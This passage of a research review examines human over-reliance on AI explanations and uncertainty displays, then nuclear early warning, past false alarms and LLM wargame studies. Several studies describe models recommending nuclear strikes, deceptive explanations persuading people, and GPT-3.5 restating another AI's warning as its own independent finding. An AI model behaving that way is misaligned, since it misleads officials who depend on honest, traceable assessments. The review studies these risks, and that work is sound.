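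More detailed displays of uncertainty had unexpected effects. Shading uncertain words raised overall agreement from 67% to 73%, and the increase was about as large for wrong answers as for right ones. Scoring each step left agreement unchanged, but people clicked on a source in only an estimated 32% of cases, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information. Perhaps they felt that a diagram of strong and weak steps made checking unnecessary. Xu and colleagues similarly found that people trusted a model more when it expressed a medium level of uncertainty, according to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025).

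### When explanations expose mistakes and when they persuade

The case for explanations is that a bad argument is easier to reject than a bare conclusion. An AI analyst might predict that a neighbouring state will attack because it has moved fuel to the border, as it did before both of its previous attacks. Even without access to the intercepts, a careful reader can see that the argument leaves out how often the state moved fuel and did not attack.

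The case against explanations is that a reader who can't check the facts will judge an explanation by how convincing it sounds. If a model mistakes water tankers in a photograph for fuel trucks, its explanation makes the mistake more persuasive, and nothing in the text would reveal it.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, found both effects with 308 people who answered difficult factual questions. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer to each question was correct, and also why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a plausible paragraph for both. Participants saw the model's answer alone, with the explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column here is the average of participants' accuracy on the two halves:

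| What accompanied the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 53% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% | 52% |

People agreed with unexplained wrong answers more than with unexplained right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. The high agreement with wrong answers therefore partly reflects what participants already believed.

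Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, while sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, as calibrated reliance requires. At the rates in the table, adding an explanation to the sources improves people's overall accuracy if the model is right more than about 57% of the time. With a model that is right 90% of the time, people would be right about 74% of the time with both and 69% with sources alone. But with both, they would accept slightly more of the model's wrong answers, which could matter more than the gain in accuracy if one of those answers were a false warning of an attack.

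The sources were real and mostly accurate, yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the model was wrong, only 37% of people who opened a source gave the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect how careful they were. In an earlier study by the same team, 16 people who described their thoughts to a researcher while using ChatGPT opened sources far more often (64% compared with 26%). Officials may likewise check sources more often in an observed exercise than at their desks.

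Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. One accompanied a "yes" answer to the question of whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it did not. Only three explanations contradicted themselves, and they concerned different questions from the others, so the contradictions may not have caused the difference.

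An explanation can also make people less inclined to ask questions. When the model gave a right answer without sources, 71% of participants said they would probably ask a follow-up question if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. The figures for wrong answers were similar. The ability to question an AI analyst is therefore a weak safeguard if its first reply satisfies the reader. Participants could not question the model, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have reacted to its further replies.

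In a study led from the US Army Research Laboratory, explaining a language model's predictions did not make people's decisions significantly more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, had 320 people predict whether students had passed a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time. Some people saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive language. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction more often, but much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance, and they slowed people's decisions.

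Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, got a much better result with logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants worked with an AI that was right on six of ten questions. The 20 people who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations accepted 89% of the AI's correct answers, compared with 63% for the 20 who saw only the answers. When the AI was wrong, the group with explanations found the correct answer 48% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. Overall, the group with explanations was right 73% of the time, compared with 60% for the AI alone.

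The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people worked out the missing part of a pattern. People who saw a language model's explanations corrected only 16% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, although the differences between groups could have been due to chance. In a smaller experiment with 27 people, accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, but their confidence did not rise. After they read or saw an explanation, their confidence rose while accuracy was 49%.

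The main difference between these studies is how much readers could check. A logic question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can test each step of an explanation against the text. Checking an explanation in words of a visual pattern requires finding each feature in the picture, and these puzzles were so hard that people working alone solved only a quarter to a third of them. A prediction about a student can be wrong even when the argument for it is sound, because the data leave out much of what determined the result. Explanations should therefore help most when the reader has the facts in front of her, has the skill and time to test the reasoning, and would see a mistake as a contradiction. They are more likely to mislead when the conclusion depends on facts she can't see, checking takes a long time, or she treats length and fluency as signs of quality.

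An intelligence assessment usually combines both situations. The official can test whether the fuel movements support the conclusion, but she cannot check whether the trucks carried fuel. Source data could help her check, just as more detail removed the Israeli officers' preference for human sources, but only if she or someone on her staff reads and can interpret the data.

The explanations in these studies were for answers that the model had given or that researchers had assigned to it, and no study was designed to deceive people about a real event. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) tested deliberate deception with 1,192 people, who rated how much they believed true and false news headlines before and after reading AI-generated text. Some saw only a wrong label, such as "true" on a false headline, while others also read a false explanation.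 Deceptive systems that gave explanations convinced people more than honest ones did. People can rarely check a headline from memory, so the participants were in much the same position as an official who hasn't seen the photographs.

### Probability, confidence and what a summary leaves out

Intelligence services have long tried to separate probability, which is how likely an event is, from confidence, which is how good the basis for that estimate is. *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards for American intelligence agencies, ties phrases to ranges of probability. "Likely" means 55% to 80%, for example, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts state their confidence separately. According to a paper from the National Intelligence University, agencies base confidence mainly on the quality of the sources, and some also consider the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question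 and the chance of deception. Senior readers have found the distinction confusing, particularly when probability and confidence appeared in the same sentence.

Language models make it easier to confuse how likely an event is with how strong the evidence for it is. If an AI analyst writes "the neighbouring state will attack, 60% confident", an official can't tell from the sentence which of these the figure describes. Neither the model's internal probabilities nor its self-reported score was designed to separate them.

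Suppose the AI analyst's estimate depends on the translation of one intercepted phone call. If the translation is right, the chance of an attack is 80%, and if it is wrong, the chance is 20%. The AI puts the chance that the translation is right at two-thirds, so its overall estimate is 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60%. A staff officer summarises this as "an attack is likely, with low confidence". An adviser with room for one line shortens it to "an attack is likely". The minister might imagine anything from 55% to 80%. More importantly, she doesn't know that a linguist could move the estimate to 80% or 20% by listening to the call again.

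*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) describes how British assessments could deliberately simplify information in this way. The study, done for the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, drew on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government. Technical experts might have a dozen facts about a model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. Analysts would reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, then to a single rating of "statistical confidence", which would help them choose the words for probability and confidence in the final report. Most participants thought the report would usually need to say only that AI had been used.

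Simplifying makes sense because ministers have little time and few could interpret a table of error rates. But a single rating can hide the reason for the uncertainty. A "moderate" rating might mean that the model has a poor record, in which case more testing would help, or that it has a good record but is being used in an unfamiliar kind of crisis, in which case independent evidence about the crisis would help.

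Hughes and colleagues also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed fictional AI output about a threat to an election. The officials examined it more critically than they would most intelligence and wanted other sources to confirm it. They trusted AI more to detect events than to explain their causes. One official felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision. Those with technical knowledge dominated the discussion.

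The exercise did not measure whether participants would accept a wrong assessment, and they may be less cautious with a human analyst's report that mentions AI only in passing.

People who pass on a forecast can preserve or remove its uncertainty. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* describes research on experts who present technological forecasts to lay people. When the experts fully embraced the forecasting tools and showed their output directly, the future looked so certain that people no longer saw a need for expert guidance. Experts who chose more carefully what to show kept the uncertainty visible. In the case of the intercepted call, the staff officer could do this by adding that the estimate depends on a translation nobody has checked.

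## How AI could affect the judgment of a nuclear warning

Decision-makers have far less time to check a nuclear warning than to check a translation behind an intelligence estimate. A missile fired from Russia reaches the United States in about half an hour, and the president hears of it only after operators and commanders have summarized the evidence. AI could help or mislead people at each step. Its effect depends largely on who can still see the sensor data when the AI gives its answer, and on how likely those people thought an attack was before the alarm.

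### From the sensors to the president

The American system is the easiest to describe because the government has released some of its rules. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, goes through a 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces. Newer rules may have replaced it, but Hayes considers the basic design still relevant.

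Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars pick up the missile later in its flight. Operators must tell a launch from background noise such as solar glare, decide whether the missile is a threat, and notify the command centres. They seek confirmation from both kinds of sensor, a practice the military calls dual phenomenology, because whatever causes a false alarm on an infrared satellite is unlikely to cause one on radar too. NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command, combines the reports, and its commander judges whether North America is under attack. Senior officers discuss a serious warning on a conference call before it goes to the president, who alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

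According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning during the Cold War and the older radars about 15, but a missile from a submarine near the coast might leave only three to seven. The Nuclear Threat Initiative calculates that if the president wants to launch American land-based missiles before incoming ones destroy them, checking the warning and preparing the launch use up nearly all of the half-hour. The president then has two or three minutes at best to weigh the options.

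| Who judges | What they can see | What an AI could do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite operators | Heat signals | Classify a flash as a launch or as glare | 25 to 30 minutes before impact |
| Radar operators | Tracks of objects in flight | Classify the objects and predict where they will land | About 15 minutes before impact |
| NORAD's commander and staff | Reports from both kinds of sensor | Combine the reports into one estimate | A few minutes, perhaps before the radars have reported |
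| Senior officers on the conference call | NORAD's assessment, their own displays and other intelligence | Judge whether the adversary intends to attack | A few minutes |
| The president | A spoken assessment and a list of options | Summarise the assessment or rank the options | Two or three minutes at best |

People who work alongside an AI that classifies heat signals can look at the same signals. Horowitz, interviewed in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, considers launch detection a fairly well-defined task and suggests that faster detection could give leaders more time. Nobody has data from a real nuclear attack, so developers would have to train the software on simulations. Horowitz points out that human operators also learn from simulations, and argues that the AI should be compared with an exhausted person watching a screen.

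That defence is weaker for an AI that judges intent. Engineers can simulate a rocket's heat from physics and test launches, but they have no comparable way to simulate what a frightened foreign leader will decide. A different problem arises if an AI combines the sensors' reports into a single figure. If the satellites report an attack and the radars detect nothing, anyone who saw only the figure would not know that the sensors disagreed.

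An AI could also miss a real launch by classifying it as glare. An operator who relied on the software would then have no alert to question, much like the mammogram readers who overlooked cancers that an AI had not marked. Designers can reduce such misses by accepting more false alarms. According to Hayes, commanders facing short-range missiles accepted more false alarms because their troops have little time to take cover, while the rules for warning of a nuclear attack on the United States put accuracy first. Both kinds of warning use the same satellites and some of the same ground stations, so an AI tuned for the troops could produce too many false alarms if it were also used for nuclear warning.

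### What nuclear states have promised

Several nuclear states have promised that people will control the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) lists the main commitments. The United States, Britain and France made this commitment in 2022 at a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. At a summit in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a non-binding document that included the same principle. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on it that November.

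Some of these promises cover only who makes the decision, not what that person reads beforehand. The Seoul document and American planning guidance from 2024 also require human involvement in actions critical to "informing" the decision. But an officer who approves an AI's classification after a glance would arguably satisfy this requirement.

Governments have published little about which AI tools they have installed. Erskine and Miller write that states are already integrating AI into their nuclear forces. Horowitz says the United States wants no AI in the deepest parts of nuclear command, but he considers some AI in early warning inevitable because conventional forces use many of the same sensors. He calls Russia the wild card. Its officials seem sceptical of letting machines decide, but the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system designed to launch missiles semi-automatically if it lost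 contact with the country's leaders and detected nuclear explosions. There is almost no information about North Korea. Horowitz also doubts that any state will let foreign inspectors examine the software in its nuclear systems, so outsiders can't verify promises about how those systems use AI.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Computers have already given officers a false warning of nuclear attack. On 9 November 1979, screens at several American command centres showed a large Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to a later posting by the National Security Archive. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post for nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, attributes the mistake to test data that inadvertently entered the live system.

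The display looked realistic because it was designed to simulate a real attack, so officers had to find reasons for doubt elsewhere. Relations with the Soviet Union were fairly calm, and staff at radar sites told the warning centre that they saw no missiles, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes three more false alarms. The first, on 28 May 1980, lasted six seconds. On 3 June, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. In less than two minutes the command had ordered its crews to start their engines, a precaution it took even when it knew the data were doubtful. Six minutes after the first false reading, the screen showed 2,020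 missiles. Six minutes after that, the display at the Pentagon's command centre began to show 200 missiles, and it soon indicated that 220 had landed.

The officers had good reasons for doubt. Their boards also showed that the satellites and radars were reporting nothing, and Brown wrote that they realised from the beginning that the alarm was probably false. The command centres' screens disagreed with one another, and NORAD's own screen, which received its data by a different route, showed no attack. Even so, the officers did not end their threat conference until 32 minutes after the first false reading, longer than a missile from Russia would have taken to arrive.

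A failing computer component had put 2s into messages that should have contained only zeros. Engineers added a program to catch the error, but it did not work when the fault recurred on 6 June. The bomber crews started their engines again, but this time NORAD immediately told the other command centres that it had no confidence in the displays. Brown also wanted to ensure that repeated false alarms did not lead anyone to ignore a real one.

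During one of these alarms, a military aide telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning. Robert Gates, a later defense secretary, recounts that the aide first reported 250 missiles and then 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when the aide called back to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates's account is usually linked to the 1979 alarm, as it is in Inter Press Service's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019). But that article is a reprint, and the original by Kimball (2019) dates the call to 3 June 1980. The later date looks more likely, since 2,200 is close to the 2,020 and 200 missiles that screens showed that night, and the aide, William Odom, wrote that he had listened to that night's conference call.

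On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, thought that a real American attack would involve many more. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) notes that he also knew the system was new and had undergone little testing. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. Sunlight and clouds had triggered the alarm, but Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for not following the rules.

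Petrov had weaker reasons to doubt his alarm than the American officers in 1980, who could see that no sensor had reported a missile. His alarm came from the sensors themselves, so he had to rely on what he knew about the system and what he thought the Americans would do. U.S.-Soviet relations were also worse than in 1979, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier.

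An AI analyst might have made Petrov's decision harder. If he had asked why the Americans would launch only five missiles, a language model could easily have written that they meant to destroy the Soviet command posts first. He would have had only minutes to notice that this explanation rested on no new evidence. In the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, ChatGPT produced a plausible paragraph supporting the wrong answer to every question.

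### How the prior chance of attack changes the meaning of an alarm

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Suppose a detector catches 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of the occasions when there is no attack. By Bayes' rule, the probability formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the chance that an alarm is real is

chance of attack after an alarm = (0.99 × prior) / (0.99 × prior + 0.001 × (1 − prior))

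where the prior is the chance of an attack before the alarm.

If the prior is 1 in 10,000, a million such occasions would include about 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them and give about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,900 occasions, so only 99 of the 1,099 alarms, or about 9%, would be real. If the prior is 1 in 100, the million occasions would include 10,000 attacks. The detector would catch 9,900 of them and give 990 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms would be real.

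A president who believed before the alarm that an attack was very unlikely should still think the alarm is probably false. With the same detector and the same message on the screen, a president who already thought there was a 1% chance of an attack should think the alarm is probably real. Even then, there is a 9% chance that retaliating would start a nuclear war by mistake.

A second sensor changes these results a great deal if it is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently:

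| Chance of attack before the alarm | One sensor gives an alarm | Both sensors give an alarm | One gives an alarm, the other does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 0.001% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

The last column shows why the silent radars were strong evidence in 1979. They would have been reassuring even in a crisis, when the prior is 1 in 100. But if one AI processes both sensors' data and misreads both in the same way, the second alarm adds almost no evidence, and an official who uses the third column will be far too sure that an attack is under way.

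A crisis may also make false alarms more common, because aircraft and missiles move more and tired staff make more mistakes. Hayes reports that operators of the short-range warning system normally take two separate actions to send a report, which guards against accidental releases, but that a site commander can reduce this to one in a crisis. If the hypothetical detector's false-alarm rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, and the prior probability of an attack were 1 in 100, only half of its alarms would be real.

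In practice nobody knows the prior probability of an attack, so officials have to estimate it from intelligence about the adversary. An AI analyst that has no role in the warning system could therefore change how officials interpret an alarm. Suppose the true chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000, but the AI analyst has spent a week wrongly reporting that the adversary is preparing to strike, and the president now believes the chance is 1 in 100. If the detector then gives an alarm, the president will think the chance of an attack is 91% when it is 9%, even if every sensor and operator has worked as intended.

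Officials could also misread an AI's estimate if they don't know whether it already accounts for how rare attacks are. If it does, and the AI reports a 9% chance of attack, an official who lowers the figure because attacks are rare has counted that rarity twice. If the screen instead shows "99%" because the detector catches 99% of attacks, an official might read it as a 99% chance that this alarm is real.

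### Experiments that put people in Petrov's position

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested whether people would follow an AI's warning when the evidence they saw contradicted it. Each of 113 participants read about five fictional crises between the United States and North Korea. For each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

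Some participants also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had controlled the content. In the fifth crisis, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI assessment put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike. The assessment used only the same 25 indicators, so the participants had all the evidence they needed to question it.

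| Group | AI's performance in the first four crises | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | No AI assessments | 8.8% |
| Reliable AI | No failures | 31.4% |
| AI with one failure | Clearly overestimated the risk in one low-risk crisis | 9.1% |

The AI's advice more than tripled the share of participants who launched, but only among those who had never seen it fail. This is better evidence of automation bias than most studies of officers provide, because the AI's advice contradicted evidence that participants could read. Participants who had seen a failure were no more likely to launch than those without an AI. They might also have rejected a correct warning, but the test could not show this because the AI's final warning was always doubtful.

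The percentages fit 11 of 35 people launching with the reliable AI, three of 34 with no AI and four of 44 with the AI that had failed. With groups this small, the data are consistent with the reliable AI raising the launch rate by anywhere from about five to about 40 percentage points.

The result may also depend on the AI's estimate of 67%. Across all the crises, people tended to launch once they put the chance of a North Korean attack above roughly 61%. Someone who initially thought the chance was 20% would have had to move 87% of the way toward the AI's estimate to reach that level. An AI that reported 55% might have influenced people's estimates nearly as much but caused far fewer launches. However, the explicit recommendation to strike may have persuaded some participants to launch even though their own estimates stayed low.

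Tao acknowledges that no group received the same warning from a human analyst. People might have deferred just as much to a human with an equally good record, as participants in some medical experiments did. Tao's participants also faced a different choice from Petrov's. His job was to judge whether an attack had already begun and report it, while they had to decide whether to start a nuclear war because an attack seemed likely.

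Most of the participants (68%) said they had no significant expertise relevant to the task. Their behaviour shows that four good results can be enough for some people to follow an AI against evidence they can read themselves, even when the imagined consequence is nuclear war. It cannot show how many warning officers or presidents would do so. Officers have trained for such decisions and may know what a false alarm looks like, but they may also have worked for years with a system they have never seen fail.

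Tao then gave the same crises to two language models, running each model ten times in each of the three conditions. With no AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the AI's warning in its explanation and described the indicators themselves as high-risk. A second AI that reads the first AI's output may repeat the first one's mistake and present it as an independent finding.

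Both models are now old. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure* reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises in a 2026 study of models including GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini. The models acted as the leaders of rival states, so the figure does not show whether newer models would defer less to another AI's warning.

### Crisis exercises with experienced players

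The best-known exercises with security professionals do not fill the gap left by Tao's participants, because they tested other things. In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran crisis games with 29 players with at least ten years' national security experience each. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a confrontation between two fictional nuclear powers over a small state allied with the players' side. The game's designers randomly assigned players to two groups and gave them identical briefings, except that only one group learned the extent of the rival's AI capabilities. Neither group received advice from an AI.

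In the opening round, this difference had no significant effect on how forcefully players responded or on whether they chose diplomatic, economic or military measures. It also did not significantly affect how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. Players who knew about the rival's AI did choose the mildest signals more often (ten times, compared with four), while the others favoured moderate ones that would test the rival's reaction. After the rival launched widespread conventional attacks in the third round, the group that did not know about the AI chose significantly stronger conventional retaliation.

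That last result comes from 29 people and is one of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. If it is right, uncertainty about an adversary's AI can make leaders act more aggressively, which gives the adversary's warning system more alarming activity to interpret. The games do not show whether experienced officials would accept an AI's warning.

*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes a Carnegie Endowment exercise in which technology and regional experts responded to an imagined Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts had a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. They immediately asked how the underlying system worked, and wanted to compare its recommendations with those of the human experts in the room. Chivvis and Kavanagh concluded that an AI adviser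 could slow a decision down, because it gives people more to interpret and verify.

The workshop had no comparison group without the assistant, and its organisers did not measure whether anyone followed bad advice. The experts also had time to ask questions. A blockade can last for weeks, but a president with two or three minutes would not have time to ask how a model had learned to recognise an attack and get a useful answer. Participants also saw a danger of groupthink, and one compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger at the table. Chivvis and Kavanagh warn that analysts may hesitate to contradict a system their superiors regard as all-knowing.

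In a more recent workshop, described in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), strategic analysts, former military advisers and others played the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. They played first without disruptive technologies, then with AI-generated misinformation and cyber disruptions, and finally with software that also warned them where bias might enter their decisions. Participants trusted AI when it supported what they already thought and dismissed it when it did not.

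If officials behave this way, their prior expectations affect their judgment in two ways. An official who expects an attack is right to find an alarm more credible than someone who doesn't expect one would, but she may also stop looking for faults in the system because its output matches her expectation. The evidence for this is thin. Pogrebna and Paul report participants' impressions but no figures, and every group played the rounds in the same order, so changes between rounds could be due to experience of the crisis. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, argues for simpler games that researchers can run dozens or hundreds of times, changing only whether the players have AI support. No exercise described here did that with experienced officials.

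### Reasons to expect more or less deference

Time pressure is the most obvious reason to expect more deference, since people in Cao's experiment stayed closer to an AI's suggestion when they had less time to reconsider it. The president also has no independent way to check a warning. Petrov could consider how the satellites worked, but a president who gets a phone call can only ask how sure the commander is. Tao notes that a real AI might draw on thousands of indicators, while participants in the thesis experiment had to read only 25.

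The strongest reason to expect less deference is that a mistake could kill millions. Someone who accepts a machine's answer to save effort should become more careful when so much is at stake. Israeli military personnel preferred human intelligence most strongly when a strike would cause high civilian harm, and the security experts in Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's study were also less willing to use force when AI had analysed the intelligence. Horowitz writes that leaders want to keep control of a crisis and that some will disregard an algorithm because they built their careers on their own judgment, though others may be dazzled by the technology.

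High stakes can also lead an official to act on a warning that she thinks is probably false, because wrongly dismissing it could leave the country unable to retaliate. Strategic Air Command did this in 1980 when it started its bombers' engines. An official who acts on an AI's warning may therefore be guarding against a small chance of disaster rather than deferring to the machine. A president who decides to wait may fully believe the warning but be reluctant to launch.

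Some states can more easily wait before responding to a nuclear warning. The two or three minutes in the American timeline apply only if the president wants to launch land-based missiles before they are destroyed, and the United States could still retaliate later with missiles on submarines. Horowitz worries more about states such as North Korea, whose leaders may fear that a first strike would leave them unable to respond. These leaders have the least time to question a warning, and ignoring a true one would also harm them most.

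The balance between trust and distrust of AI also differs along the warning chain. Operators who handle routine signals every day are most likely to see an AI be right for months and stop checking it. The president may rarely use the system and may distrust AI, but that distrust will not help if the warning is presented as the NORAD commander's own judgment. If software weighs a satellite alarm against a radar that has detected nothing, calculates a high probability of attack, and the commander accepts that estimate, the president will hear a trusted officer express high confidence that an attack is under way.

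A warning can make the next one more convincing even if everyone doubts it. Tao describes how a false warning might lead a state to put its nuclear forces on alert, and its rival might see this as a threat and do the same. Because the rival's preparations would be real, the first state's officials would be right to raise their estimate of the chance of attack. If that estimate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, a second false alarm from the hypothetical detector would look 91% likely to be true.

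## Whether a good record justifies trusting an AI analyst in a nuclear crisis

The most natural reason to believe an AI analyst's warning is that the system has been right before. A defence minister might put the argument to a president like this:

1. The AI analyst has been accurate.
2. This crisis resembles the cases in which it was accurate.
3. When it makes mistakes, they are accidental.
4. So its warning deserves the weight that its record suggests.

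People reason this way about weather forecasts and blood tests, and they are usually right to. The conclusion is reasonable if all three premises are true, but in a nuclear crisis officials would struggle to establish any of them.

### How much accuracy a record can establish

A perfect record may not show that an AI analyst can recognize a coming nuclear attack. If the analyst reports every morning for ten years that no attack is coming, and none comes, it has been right every time, but a system that always gave the same report without examining any evidence would have been right just as often. An official needs to know how often the analyst's warnings came true, and how often an attack came without one.

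Ruling out rare errors also takes a very long record. The hypothetical detector in the previous section gave a false alarm on one quiet occasion in 1,000. To be reasonably sure that an AI analyst does no worse, an evaluator would need to see it go about 3,000 quiet occasions without a false alarm. A system with exactly the detector's error rate would do that only 5% of the time. At one occasion a day, the test would take more than eight years, and developers replace their models much sooner.

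A language model's answers also vary from one run to the next, so its record is an average over many runs, while a president might hear the result of only one. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models what a state should do in 151 nuclear-policy scenarios, about half of them concerned with escalation. Each model received each prompt five times, with only the order of the options changed. The models gave the same answer all five times on just 43% of the escalation prompts. The researchers had no correct answers to grade against, so they measured consistency, not accuracy, but a model can't be reliably right about a question if its answer keeps changing.

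### Why judgments of nuclear intent have almost no scored cases

An evaluator can test an AI analyst's vehicle counts simply by comparing them with a person's counts from the same photographs. Testing its judgment of whether a nuclear-armed leader means to attack requires cases in which the leader's intention later became known, and there are hardly any. As Panda and Reddie (2026) point out in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other.

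An AI's warnings are hard to score in crises that ended peacefully. If it warned of an attack and none came, the adversary's leader may never have intended one, or may have changed his mind. He may also have backed down because the warning led the other side to prepare, in which case a correct warning would count as a false alarm.

Suppose historians agreed on what leaders had intended in 20 past crises, and an AI analyst judged 18 of them correctly. Its true accuracy on such cases could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The AI might also have recalled the outcomes from history books in its training data without working anything out. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes Napoleonic wargames with AI players in which France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation in the game.

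An AI analyst that is accurate on routine questions may not be accurate about what an adversary will do in a nuclear crisis. An army's fuel consumption depends on how many vehicles it has and how far they drive, and it varies little between exercises. Whether a frightened leader will order a nuclear strike may depend on a conversation he hasn't had yet, and he has strong reasons to hide his thinking. The adversary might even have handed some decisions to an AI. Experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan exercise found it very difficult to interpret the adversary's intentions when presented with that possibility. An AI analyst with a good record of assessing human leaders would have no record of assessing such an adversary.

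Seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can also change a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a fictional nuclear power that was already winning a contest against a rival unable to retaliate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and none of the Japanese runs. The rate rose to 93% when the English prompt included an added instruction to write out all analysis in English.

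Touchent presented the task as an academic game in which the leadership expected to win, and used only 30 runs per condition. Five of the other models recommended a strike in most runs regardless of the language. The percentages therefore don't predict what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they suggest that a model's record under one set of instructions may not apply after staff reword them.

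### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Because real cases are rare, some researchers use simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

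The study is best known for the figure of 95%, which it reports for two different things. Both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, in 95% of games, and this is the figure in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026). Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes on military targets, in 95% of games. That was 20 of the 21 matches, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*, counting every match in which at least one side reached that level. The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself.

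Other ways of counting the same games give very different figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 95% |
| Games in which a particular model reached that level | 64% (GPT-5.2), 79% (Gemini), 86% (Claude) |
| Share of the most aggressive model's actions at that level | At most 11% |
| Games that ended in all-out nuclear war | 3 of 21 |
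| Games in which a model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war | 1 of 21 |

"Use" is also a loose description, because Payne counts every action from limited nuclear use upwards, and two of the more severe actions are threats of a larger strike. A game could therefore count even if no weapon went off.

The 11% figure comes from *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong that focuses on one of Payne's rules. To represent the confusion of war, the game gave each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe than the player had chosen. These accidents could only escalate a crisis. They caused two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and the game ended before it could respond.

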